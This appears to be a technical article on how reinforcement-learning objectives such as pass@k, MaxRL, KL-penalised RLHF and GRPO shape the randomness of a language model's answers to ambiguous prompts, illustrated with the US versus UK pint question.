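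One experiment demonstrated the effect by turning image classification into a repeated guessing game. The agent guesses which of ten categories a picture of clothing belongs to. A wrong guess costs 1 point, and the agent guesses again about the same picture, up to 20 times. A DQN agent, which does Q-learning with a neural network, was trained on 10,000 pictures. It learned to give one fixed answer for each picture, which is the best policy for pictures whose categories it has learned. On a new picture, it was either right immediately or repeated the same mistake until the game ended. Two variants did better on new pictures, although all three agents did equally well in training. One variant guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked through the categories from most to least likely.

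Suppose an agent correctly judges that a picture is 90% likely to be a shirt and 10% likely to be a coat. Always guessing "shirt" loses 2 points on average, because the agent makes 20 wrong guesses one time in ten. The square-root policy guesses "shirt" 75% of the time and loses about 0.6 points. Trying the categories in order, from most to least likely, loses 0.1.

The square-root rule is exact only if later mistakes count as much as earlier ones. With a discount of zero, only the first guess counts, so the best policy is a fixed answer. For discounts in between, Ghosh and colleagues' formula for the expected return implies that the best policy for the pint question is to answer 16 on 56% of tries at a discount of 0.9, 65% at 0.5, and every try below about 0.18. At a discount of 0.67, the best rate happens to be 60%, the same as the share of Americans.

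Making a policy more random is a poor substitute for working out where randomness helps. Many reinforcement-learning methods add an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over actions. Eysenbach and Levine show that such a bonus can produce exactly the square-root policy, but only if the reward for each answer is half the logarithm of its probability of being right, so whoever sets the rewards must already know those probabilities. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an entropy bonus can do arbitrarily badly if it doesn't depend on what the agent is uncertain about. A good maze-solving agent, for example, would move decisively in mazes like those it has seen and explore at random only in unfamiliar ones. Ghosh and colleagues also construct a case where the best action overall is not the best in any of the possible environments, much like the safe third action Montúfar and colleagues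 describe.

Their own method, LEEP, trains four policies on different random selections of the training levels. It penalizes each policy for departing from a combined policy, which gives substantial probability to any action that at least one of the four is likely to take. The combined policy is therefore more random where the four disagree. They tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new game levels automatically, and compared it with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, with an entropy bonus. After training on 200 levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels in three games and about the same in the fourth. When they cut the training set for the maze game to 50 levels, PPO ended up worse than the random policy it had started from, but LEEP did not. Four policies trained without the penalty beat PPO but not LEEP, so combining several policies accounts for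 only part of the gain.

### Pass@k

Researchers who test language models on mathematics and code often let a model try each problem $k$ times and count the problem as solved if any of the attempts is right. The share of problems solved this way is known as pass@k. It is a useful measure when something can pick out the right attempt, such as a set of software tests. To estimate it, researchers draw $n$ samples, with $n$ at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one of those:

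$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

On the pint question, a model that answers 16 with probability $\pi$ fails an American on both of two tries with probability $(1-\pi)^2$, and a Briton with probability $\pi^2$. Its score is therefore

$$\text{pass@2} = 1 - 0.6\,(1-\pi)^2 - 0.4\,\pi^2.$$

A fixed answer of 16 scores 0.60 and a 60/40 policy scores 0.76. The derivative, $1.2(1-\pi) - 0.8\pi$, is zero at $\pi = 0.6$, so no other odds do better. For $k$ samples, the same calculation gives

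$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/(k-1)}.$$

With three samples, the best policy is 55/45 and scores 0.88. With ten, it is 51/49. The best policy gets closer to even odds as the number of samples grows, because the main remaining risk is that one of the two answers never comes up. A model that could see its first sample would give the other answer on its second try and always score 1.

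### Do base models overtake their trained versions?

RLVR normally rewards each attempt separately, which amounts to training on pass@1. Suppose a model can't tell which of two methods will solve a given mathematics problem. Training on pass@1 favours the method that works more often, and the model may stop using the other one. A base model that still uses both would do worse with one sample and could do better with many.

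In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions that other researchers had trained by RLVR. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave both versions the same prompts, without worked examples that might have helped the base models, and sampled at a temperature of 0.6. The trained models did better with one try ($k = 1$), but as $k$ rose to the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and passed them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at $k = 128$. During RLVR training, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell.

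With enough tries, a model may reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 problems with an accuracy below 5%, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. The trained model had also solved 25 such problems, and 23 had at least one sound solution. Luck therefore doesn't explain the result on that benchmark. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in code generation, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by chance, and in visual reasoning.

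They conclude that RLVR, as then practised, made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without teaching them new ones. The evidence for the narrowing is stronger than the evidence that RLVR in general can't teach new solutions. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, also saw pass@k fall at large $k$ when they trained two Qwen3 base models with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm with which most of the models in the earlier comparison had been trained. But their paper also cites three studies in which reinforcement learning raised pass@k. In one, ProRL, training on a mixture of reasoning puzzles raised pass@k on a type of puzzle the model had not trained on. In another, models learned new skills by combining old ones. The third found gains mainly on tasks less likely to have appeared in the base model's training text.

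Tajwar and colleagues blame the objective. They trained a small model to find its way through mazes given as text, using several methods. One was PKPO, which Walder and Karkhanis published in 2025 and which trains directly on pass@k. Another was their own method, MaxRL. Scores are percentages of mazes solved:

| Training method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 47.2 | 54.0 |
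| PKPO, set to 16 samples | 74.5 | 77.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 |

After GRPO, 255 extra tries raised the success rate by only 3.4 percentage points, so the model must have been making nearly the same attempt every time. The entropy bonus helped a little. Training on pass@k helped much more and also raised pass@1.

Pass@k training puts more weight on hard problems than ordinary training does. If the model solves a problem with probability $q$ on each try, then pass@k is $1-(1-q)^k$, and a small increase in $q$ raises it by $k(1-q)^{k-1}$ times as much. With $k = 16$, this weight is about 14 for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, compared with 1 in ordinary training. For a problem that it solves half the time, the weight is only 0.0005, so training on pass@16 does almost nothing to make the model solve that problem more reliably.

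*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports this weakness in a task where a model draws a box around an object in a photograph. PKPO matched the paper's method when only the best of 1,024 boxes counted, but scored well below it on the average box.

### Rewarding the logarithm of success

MaxRL stands for maximum likelihood reinforcement learning. It raises the average logarithm of the success probability, where ordinary RLVR raises the average success probability itself. The logarithm has a series expansion that connects it to pass@k:

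$$\ln q = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-q)^k}{k}.$$

The chance that $k$ tries all fail is $(1-q)^k$, so raising $\ln q$ means raising the sum of pass@1, half of pass@2, a third of pass@3 and so on. Ordinary RLVR keeps only the first term, pass@1. With $\ln q$, the weight on a problem is $1/q$, which favours hard problems but still counts easier ones. The weight is 100 for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time and 2 for one that it solves half the time.

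In practice this takes a one-line change. For each prompt, the trainer draws $N$ replies, of which $K$ are correct. Ordinary policy-gradient training adds up the updates from the correct replies and divides by $N$, whereas MaxRL divides by $K$. If only one reply in 16 is correct, it counts 16 times as much as in ordinary training, and if none is correct, the prompt has no effect. Tajwar and colleagues prove that dividing by $K$ is equivalent, on average, to using the first $N$ terms of the series. (The version they ran also subtracts a baseline to reduce noise, which leaves $N-1$ terms.) Drawing more samples therefore changes what the method optimizes as well as making the updates less noisy.

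Now suppose that the training data contains the pint question many times, with 16 as the correct answer 60% of the time and 20 the other 40%. The success probability is $\pi$ for the first group and $1-\pi$ for the second, so the objective is

$$0.6 \ln \pi + 0.4 \ln (1-\pi).$$

The derivative of the two-answer objective $0.6 \ln \pi + 0.4 \ln(1-\pi)$ is $0.6/\pi - 0.4/(1-\pi)$, which is zero at $\pi = 0.6$. With more than two answers, the objective is $\sum_i p_i \ln \pi_i$, and its maximum is always at $\pi_i = p_i$. If a policy gives zero probability to an answer that is sometimes right, its objective is minus infinity. This objective is the expected logarithmic score. Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, but here it applies to the model's answer probabilities rather than to a confidence the model states.

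The match is exact only for the full series. With one term, the best policy is to answer 16 every time. With two terms it answers 16 on 80% of samples, with three on 68%, and with 15, the number that 16 samples per prompt provide, on 60.0%. GRPO never achieves this match. It weights a prompt by $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is the same for a success probability of $\pi$ as for one of $1-\pi$, so the American and British versions of the question get equal weight and the larger group determines the answer.

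MaxRL matches the probabilities in the training data. If the answer key lists only 16, the best policy is to answer 16 every time, regardless of who uses the model later. If the key always accepts both answers, all mixtures of the two are equally good.

Tajwar and colleagues do not make this argument. They define each input as having one correct answer and recommend MaxRL because it improves accuracy and coverage. They mention calibration as background, noting that the usual logarithmic training loss for classifiers is a proper scoring rule and that models trained on it can still be miscalibrated. However, one of their experiments supports the connection. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, MaxRL performed about as well as training on that loss directly once it had at least 1,024 samples per image.

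The experiments with language models used about 50,000 mathematics problems for training, with 16 samples each. MaxRL had a higher pass@k than both the base model and the GRPO-trained model in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. Its pass@1 was similar to GRPO's or better. This is further evidence that reinforcement learning does not always reduce coverage.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues extend the idea to rewards that come in degrees. Their objective, TailRL, considers every possible reward threshold between 0 and 1 and averages the logarithm of the probability of exceeding it:

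$$\int_0^1 \ln \Pr(r > \tau)\, d\tau.$$

If a reply can only be right or wrong, all thresholds define the same event, so TailRL is identical to MaxRL and its best policy for the pint question is also 60/40. The researchers' case for TailRL, like the case for MaxRL, is about finding rare, high-scoring replies.

In one experiment with TailRL, a small language model was trained to rewrite slow programs so that they ran faster. An incorrect program earned 0, and a correct one earned its speed relative to the original, so copying the original earned 1. Before training, 2.1% of the model's attempts were both correct and faster. With GRPO and RLOO, another common algorithm, the model learned to copy the original, and its average reward settled just below 1. With TailRL, the average was 2.92. Training with GRPO and RLOO therefore got stuck concentrating on one reply, even though another policy would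 have earned a higher average reward, which is the quantity both algorithms are meant to maximize.

### Which odds are best?

How random the best policy is depends on the objective, and its answer probabilities match the true probabilities only in special cases. The table gives the best policy for the pint question and for a question with three possible answers that are right 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. All figures are rounded percentages.

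| Objective | Two answers (60/40) | Three answers (50/30/20) |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 100/0 | 100/0/0 |
| Right at least once in 2 tries | 60/40 | 61/35/3 |
| Right at least once in 3 tries | 55/45 | 48/33/18 |
| Right at least once in 10 tries | 51/49 | 37/33/30 |
| Fewest tries until right | 55/45 | 42/32/26 |
| Highest average log of success | 60/40 | 50/30/20 |

Pass@2 matches the true odds when there are two possible answers, but with three it nearly drops the least likely one, because two tries can cover at most two answers. Of these objectives, only the logarithm of success matches the true odds for any number of answers. Even then, the match results from the trainer's choice of objective and doesn't depend on how many tries the user gets.

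## An ambiguous prompt answered once

Most people who ask how many fluid ounces are in a pint read one reply and act on it. They don't press "regenerate", and no checker picks the best of ten samples. The reasons for randomizing in the corridor and the guessing games don't apply here, and the best policy is to answer 16 every time.

### Why a fixed answer scores best

Let $P(s \mid x)$ be the probability that the asker is in state $s$, given the prompt $x$, and let $r(s,a)$ be the reward for reply $a$ in that state. Averaging over the states gives each reply a single expected reward, $\bar r(x,a) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, r(s,a)$. The expected reward of the whole policy is then

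$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, \bar r(x,a).$$

The expected reward is linear in the reply probabilities, so some deterministic policy is always optimal, as in an MDP. Unlike the agent in the corridor, the model uses each probability only once, and its reply has no effect on who asked.

On the pint question, answering 16 has an expected reward of 0.6 and answering 20 has 0.4, so a model that answers 16 with probability $\pi$ scores $0.4 + 0.2\pi$ on average. Always answering 16 scores 0.60, while sampling at the true odds of 60/40 scores 0.52. With three possible answers that are right 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, sampling at those odds scores 0.38, while always giving the most likely answer scores 0.50.

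| Policy | Americans answered correctly | Britons answered correctly | All askers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 16 | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 16 and 20 at 60/40 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| 16 and 20 at 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Among 100 askers, switching from the fixed answer to a 60/40 split gives 16 Britons the right answer and 24 Americans the wrong one. A fixed answer also means that someone who asks twice gets the same reply, and that a developer can reproduce a reported mistake.

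The argument against the fixed answer is that every error falls on the same people, and asking again never helps them (third column). A trainer who cared most about the worse-served group would maximize the smaller of $\pi$ and $1-\pi$. That objective isn't linear, and a fair coin maximizes it. But the coin lowers accuracy for Americans to 50% and gives a Briton no way to tell whether a reply is correct.

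Another objection is that a model with only one answer has lost information. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, concede that in tasks such as translation one may want only the single best output. But they reply that a full distribution lets people measure the model's uncertainty, and that methods using the whole distribution can improve on the single most likely output, which is often poor. A developer who wants a fixed answer to the pint question also doesn't need to train the alternative away. If both answers are single tokens, a 60/40 model run at temperature 0 answers 16 every time and scores the same 0.60. Sampling the same model at temperature 1 still gives the other answer 40% of the time.

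### How training reaches the fixed answer

Suppose that a softmax turns two numerical preferences into the probabilities $\pi_1$ of answering 16 and $\pi_2$ of answering 20. The log-odds, $\ln(\pi_1/\pi_2)$, are the difference between the two preferences. Let $\Delta$ be the reward gap, here 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The slope of the expected reward is $\pi_1\pi_2\Delta$ in the first preference and $-\pi_1\pi_2\Delta$ in the second, so when a policy-gradient method follows the slope,

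$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = 2\,\pi_1\pi_2\,\Delta,$$

where $t$ is the number of updates times the step size. The right-hand side is positive whenever both answers have some probability, so the log-odds never stop growing. They do slow down, because $\pi_2$ shrinks. From 60/40, the model reaches 90% at $t = 29$, 99% at $t = 266$ and 99.9% at about $t = 2{,}530$.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the equation for any number of outcomes. Each outcome's update is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. The more often the model gives an answer, the larger that answer's update, which makes the answer even more frequent. They conclude that collapse comes from the objective itself and would happen even with perfect exploration. They describe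 the ratio between outcomes as growing exponentially, but with two answers it grows only in proportion to $t$ in the long run, so collapse is slower but just as certain.

The gap is 0.2 when the training rewards reflect the real mix of askers, but many datasets store one answer per prompt. If the stored answer is 16, 16 always earns 1 and 20 always earns 0, so the gap is 1 and training runs five times as fast, reaching 99% at $t = 53$. If a British annotator wrote 20, the gap is just as large in the other direction, and the model learns to answer 20 to everyone, which is right for only 40% of them.

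Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by the model's current probability of giving that answer. This cancels the feedback, and training settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards. With rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, the model would give the two answers 60% and 40% of the time, which would lower the single-reply score to 0.52. The method therefore makes sense only if the trainer wants variety for some other reason.

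Dividing the rewards would also do nothing if each copy of the question had one stored answer and the trainer used GRPO, the algorithm that Sinha and colleagues modify. The reward of every correct reply would then be divided by the same number. GRPO cancels that division because it draws a group of replies to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation.

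In a grid world with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region even with an entropy bonus, while the corrected version covered all four. The distance to the intended distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. In a four-dimensional version, the distance fell less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

### Adding a KL penalty

A KL penalty makes the objective nonlinear:

$$\sum_i \pi_i r_i - \beta \sum_i \pi_i \ln\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}}.$$

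At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another must not help. This requires $r_i - \beta \ln(\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref},i})$ to be the same for every answer, and solving for $\pi_i$ gives

$$\pi_i = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref},i}\, e^{r_i/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With two answers, the best log-odds are the reference model's log-odds plus $\Delta/\beta$. The penalty therefore gives training a stopping point, but the distance to that point is inversely proportional to beta. The table shows how often the best policy answers 16 if the reference model does so 60% of the time.

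| Beta | Rewards 0.6 and 0.4 | One stored answer (1 and 0) | Both answers accepted (1 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 99.997% | 60% |
| 0.01 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 60% |

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, the updating of beliefs on evidence. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence from the reward, and the best policy is the posterior. Training with a KL penalty is then a form of variational inference, fitting a distribution to a posterior that is hard to compute directly.

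For the pint question, the base model's prior odds are 1.5 to 1 in favour of 16, and the reward multiplies them by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. That factor is 1.2 when $\beta$ is 1, 7.4 when it is 0.1 and 485 million when it is 0.01. With a small $\beta$, a modest difference in reward therefore shifts the odds as much as overwhelming evidence would, even though it shows only which reply has the higher reward and adds no information about who is asking. The prior odds already reflect the 60/40 mix of askers, and the rewards depend on the same mix, so it is counted twice.

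On the Bayesian view, choosing a target distribution and training a model to match it are separate problems. Korbak and colleagues use this separation to explain why fine-tuning with a KL penalty works. Without the penalty, even a perfect reward function and perfect exploration would lead to a model that produces only the highest-scoring text. They argue that the penalty preserves the model's original fluency and diversity. They point out that another method, which minimizes a divergence but isn't reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. This suggests to them that the penalty matters more than the reward maximization, and they doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework for fine-tuning language models.

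GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) start from the same formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* but reach a much less reassuring conclusion. They argue that the target is often concentrated on one answer, so even a perfect training algorithm would produce a model with almost no variety. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability, a reward gap of 0.1 at a beta of 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, makes the higher-reward answer more than 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

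If the two answers earn equal rewards, they keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever beta is. If the grader accepted both answers to the pint question, the odds would stay at 60/40. A ratio of 15 to 1 would also stay the same, and lowering beta would not raise the rarer answer's share.

Beta matters most when the reward and the reference model favour different answers. Suppose a company launches the model in a market where 60% of users are British, so the average reward is 0.6 for answering 20 and 0.4 for answering 16, while the reference model still answers 16 on 60% of samples. The best policy answers 16 more often if beta is above 0.49 and 20 more often if it is below.

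*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) disagrees with GX-Chen and colleagues, proving that a KL penalty "prevents mode collapse" because every answer keeps a nonzero probability. The proof is correct, but that probability can be very small. At a beta of 0.01 and a gap of 0.2, the best policy answers 20 about once in 730 million samples. Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition, but British users would not notice the difference between that probability and zero.

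#### Reversing the divergence

The usual penalty, called reverse KL, averages over the replies of the model in training. Forward KL averages over the reference model's replies instead, so it becomes infinite if the trained model completely drops an answer that the reference model gives. Some researchers have therefore expected it to preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy under this penalty is

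$$\pi_i = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref},i}}{\Lambda - r_i},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number larger than every reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the pint question with rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, this gives 16 a share of 65% at a beta of 1, 85% at 0.1, 98% at 0.01 and 99.8% at 0.001. Forward KL is clearly gentler, since the share of 20 shrinks roughly in proportion to beta and not exponentially. It still leaves one dominant answer at the low values that trainers use, and it too preserves the reference ratio when rewards are equal.

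### Changing the target: MARA

GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy is to adjust the rewards so that the target distribution includes every good answer. They call it Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA, and it adds a few steps to ordinary training:

1. Draw a batch of replies, score them, and set a threshold for what counts as good.
2. Among the good replies, choose as the anchor $z$ the one that the reference model finds most likely.
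3. Replace the reward of every good reply $y$ with $R(z) + \beta\,[\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$.
4. Leave the other rewards as they are, and update the model as usual.

The bonus in step 3 exactly offsets the higher probability the reference model gives the anchor, so the best policy gives all good replies the same probability. The bonus can be tiny. If a grader accepts both pint sizes and beta is 0.01, the anchor is 16, and raising the reward for 20 from 1 to 1.004 moves the optimum from 60/40 to 50/50.

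In one test, a language model with 3 billion parameters was asked for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded equally for either answer if the format was right. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended with the model giving a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. Many runs with MARA ended with the model giving the two numbers about equally often, and it still learned the format.

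They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on real user prompts, using a reward model for the scores. They then tested it on creative questions with a different reward model:

| Model | Reward on the test | Distinct kinds of reply | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
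| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The evidence for more variety is weaker here than in the number task. The counts of distinct replies have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version stands out. Semantic diversity fell below its starting level under every method.

MARA suits questions with several good answers better than it suits aliased inputs. When the rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, no threshold makes the model split its answers 60/40. With a threshold of 0.5, only 16 counts as good and the model converges on it as before. With a threshold of 0.4, both answers count as good and the model gives them equally often, which lowers the single-reply score to 0.50.

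### Falling entropy in practice

Entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, falls from 0.97 bits to 0.08 when the pint answers go from 60/40 to 99/1. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked it during RLVR on 11 open models from four families, using three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. Entropy then continued toward zero. The relation between performance $R$ and entropy $H$ closely followed

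$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ for each model. Constants fitted to the first 36 updates predicted performance over the next 200 to within about 1%. The formula implies a ceiling of $b - a$ when the entropy runs out.

Cui and colleagues argue that entropy falls when the actions a model already favours also have high advantages. In the pint question, 16 is the likelier answer and also earns more reward, so entropy falls from the first update. If the model began with only 40% on 16, entropy would rise until the two answers were equally likely, then fall. Cui and colleagues found that the first pattern, in which the favoured actions have high advantages, dominates throughout training.

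A small share of tokens accounts for much of the fall in entropy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the code's documentation, describes two ways to limit updates on those tokens. The first drops some of them from the update, and the second applies a KL penalty only to them. *Recipe* reports that the second method kept entropy more than ten times higher than GRPO did once GRPO's had levelled off. Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model.

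Later work has confirmed that entropy falls, but not that there is a fixed trade-off between entropy and performance. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy stayed near that level while accuracy on a competition benchmark kept improving, and final accuracy was higher than without the bonus. GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and raising the upper limit from 20% to 28% was enough to make entropy increase. Less varied training data made entropy fall further.

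*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports a case at the other extreme, in which one training method drove entropy close to zero early on, yet the resulting 7-billion-parameter model solved 71% of the problems on a standard mathematics benchmark. Methods that preserved more entropy were not consistently better. With one of Cui and colleagues' remedies, accuracy in the same comparison dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 updates, while replies grew until they hit the length limit.

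Falling entropy is still a routine problem in model training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 updates, and by then it had stopped exploring. One common response is to raise the sampling temperature during training, but according to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), this only delays the fall.

Most of these figures are averages over tokens, so different wordings of the same answer can raise them. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures answer-level entropy separately, using the final answers from 32 samples per question.

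*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) also groups replies by final answer, with 256 samples per question, and compares two small models before and after RLVR. Answer entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions the base model almost never solved. On those, the trained models often became more consistent in giving a wrong answer.

### When the rewards are equal

If the grader accepts both 16 and 20, the two answers earn the same reward, so no difference in reward pushes training toward either. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that any policy whose replies are all correct is then optimal, whether it always gives the same reply or spreads its probability over many. The policy the model ends up with depends on the training updates.

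Under GRPO, all correct replies in a group have the same advantage, so the total push toward an answer is proportional to how often it appeared. Lochab and colleagues derive the expected change in the log-odds between two correct answers after one update:

$$\eta\, A^{+} K\,(\pi_1 - \pi_2),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $A^{+}$ the shared advantage and $K$ the number of replies in the group. A model that answers 16 more often than 20, and occasionally gets the question wrong, will therefore drift toward 16 even though both answers earn the same. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about GRPO's average behaviour: whichever correct answer starts ahead eventually takes over, and only an exact tie lasts.

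It also predicts that the probability of wrong answers should spread evenly among them, which is hard to reconcile with the narrowing on very difficult questions. But GRPO makes no update for a prompt when every reply in the group is wrong, so the narrowing on those questions presumably carries over from training on easier ones.

Sampling noise disrupts even an exact tie. If a model answers "16" and "20" equally often, a group of 16 correct replies will split evenly between them only about 20% of the time. When the group also contains a few wrong replies, the answer that happens to be ahead is reinforced more, so it is more likely to lead in the next group.

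Lochab and colleagues observed this in a small simulation with three correct outputs. Starting from equal probabilities, GRPO collapsed onto one of the three, and which one varied by chance. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proves that with small enough steps and no KL penalty, both REINFORCE and GRPO converge with probability 1 to just one of several equally good actions. So noise can start the collapse, and the collapse then completes because more frequent answers are reinforced more. A rare answer is unlikely to recover. At a probability of 1%, it appears in only 15% of groups of 16, and when it doesn't appear, nothing raises its probability.

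This can happen under GRPO only while the model still makes mistakes. If every reply in a group is correct, each reward equals the group average, so the advantages and the update for that prompt are zero. A model that already answered 16 or 20 every time would keep the same odds of giving each answer, unless training on other prompts changed them.

A KL penalty should also help, because it pulls the odds back toward the reference model's. In GX-Chen and colleagues' number task, though, most runs still collapsed with a beta between 0.001 and 0.03. Under their formula, equal rewards preserve the base model's ratio, so the formula can't explain the complete loss of one number unless the base model was already extremely lopsided. A likely cause is sampling noise and feedback early in training, when the model was still getting the format wrong.

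Drawing more replies per prompt reduces the noise. *Rate or Fate?* compares this noise to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population, and shows that quadrupling the number of replies per prompt halves the fluctuations. Drawing more replies does not remove the average shift toward the leading answer.

Lochab and colleagues counter the drift by giving larger updates to correct replies to which the model currently assigns lower probability. In tests on three models, their method raised the average share of problems solved within 64 tries by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points over GRPO. Single-try accuracy stayed about the same for two models and fell by 2 points for the smallest. Like MARA, the method aims for equal probability on every correct answer, so if the grader accepted both pint sizes, it would train the model towards a 50/50 split between them regardless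 of the mix of askers.

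## Human raters who want different answers

In RLHF the reward comes from people, who read the pint question as being about their own country's pint. Shown the replies "16" and "20", an American rater picks 16 and a British rater picks 20. The reward model is trained on the prompt, the replies and the choice, but not the rater's country, so its input is aliased too.

### From comparisons to a reward

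RLHF usually turns choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. Each reply $a$ has a reward $r(a)$, and the probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}.$$

Training fits the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. Only the gap between two rewards matters, because adding the same number to both does not change the predicted choices. If 60% of raters prefer 16 and 40% prefer 20, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

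The formula suits raters who share one standard and sometimes make mistakes. For such raters, a 60/40 split means that the answer 16 is slightly better than the answer 20. But the gap is also 0.41 if the split comes from two groups who are each certain, and each right about the pint they use.

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty then adds the gap divided by beta to the reference model's log-odds. This table gives the resulting share of 16:

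| Reference model's split (16/20) | Beta 1 | Beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 69% | 99% |
| 50/50 | 60% | 98% |
| 40/60 | 50% | 97% |

The trained model reproduces the raters' 60/40 split only if beta is 1 and the reference model has no preference of its own. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that typical values of beta raise each opinion's share to the 10th or 100th power. At the 100th power, even a 51/49 split becomes 98/2.

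Splits like these are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections of more than 10,000 reply pairs each, with at least three raters per pair. Leaving aside ties and slight preferences, raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and traced 20% to 22% of them to underspecified prompts, where each reply answered a different valid reading. Disagreements about reply length were about twice as common.

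Reward models scored the two replies nearly as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed. One model, trained to predict ratings on a five-point scale, scored them 1.57 points apart when raters agreed and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. Many developers also replace the individual labels with a majority vote, which widens the gap. With three raters drawn at random for each copy of the pint question, the answer 16 wins the vote 65% of the time, and the fitted gap rises from 0.41 to 0.61.

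### Pooled comparisons as an election

With more than two candidate replies, pooling has stranger effects. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. They prove that Bradley–Terry training then ranks replies by their Borda count, which in this setting is the average probability that a reply beats the others. (The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate scores points for every rival placed below it.)

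Training adjusts each reply's reward until the formula's predicted win rate for that reply, averaged over its opponents, matches the win rate in the data. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average, so ranking replies by reward gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair of replies equally often.

A third possible reply is "16 in the US, 20 in the UK", or "both" for short. If raters slightly prefer the plain answer for their own country to "both", but much prefer "both" to the wrong answer, then Americans rank the replies 16, both, 20, and Britons rank them 20, both, 16. For the last column, the plain answer for a rater's own country is worth 1, "both" is worth 0.9 and the wrong answer is worth 0.

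| Reply | Against 16 | Against both | Against 20 | Borda count | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Both | 40% | – | 60% | 50% | 0.90 |
| 20 | 40% | 40% | – | 40% | 0.40 |

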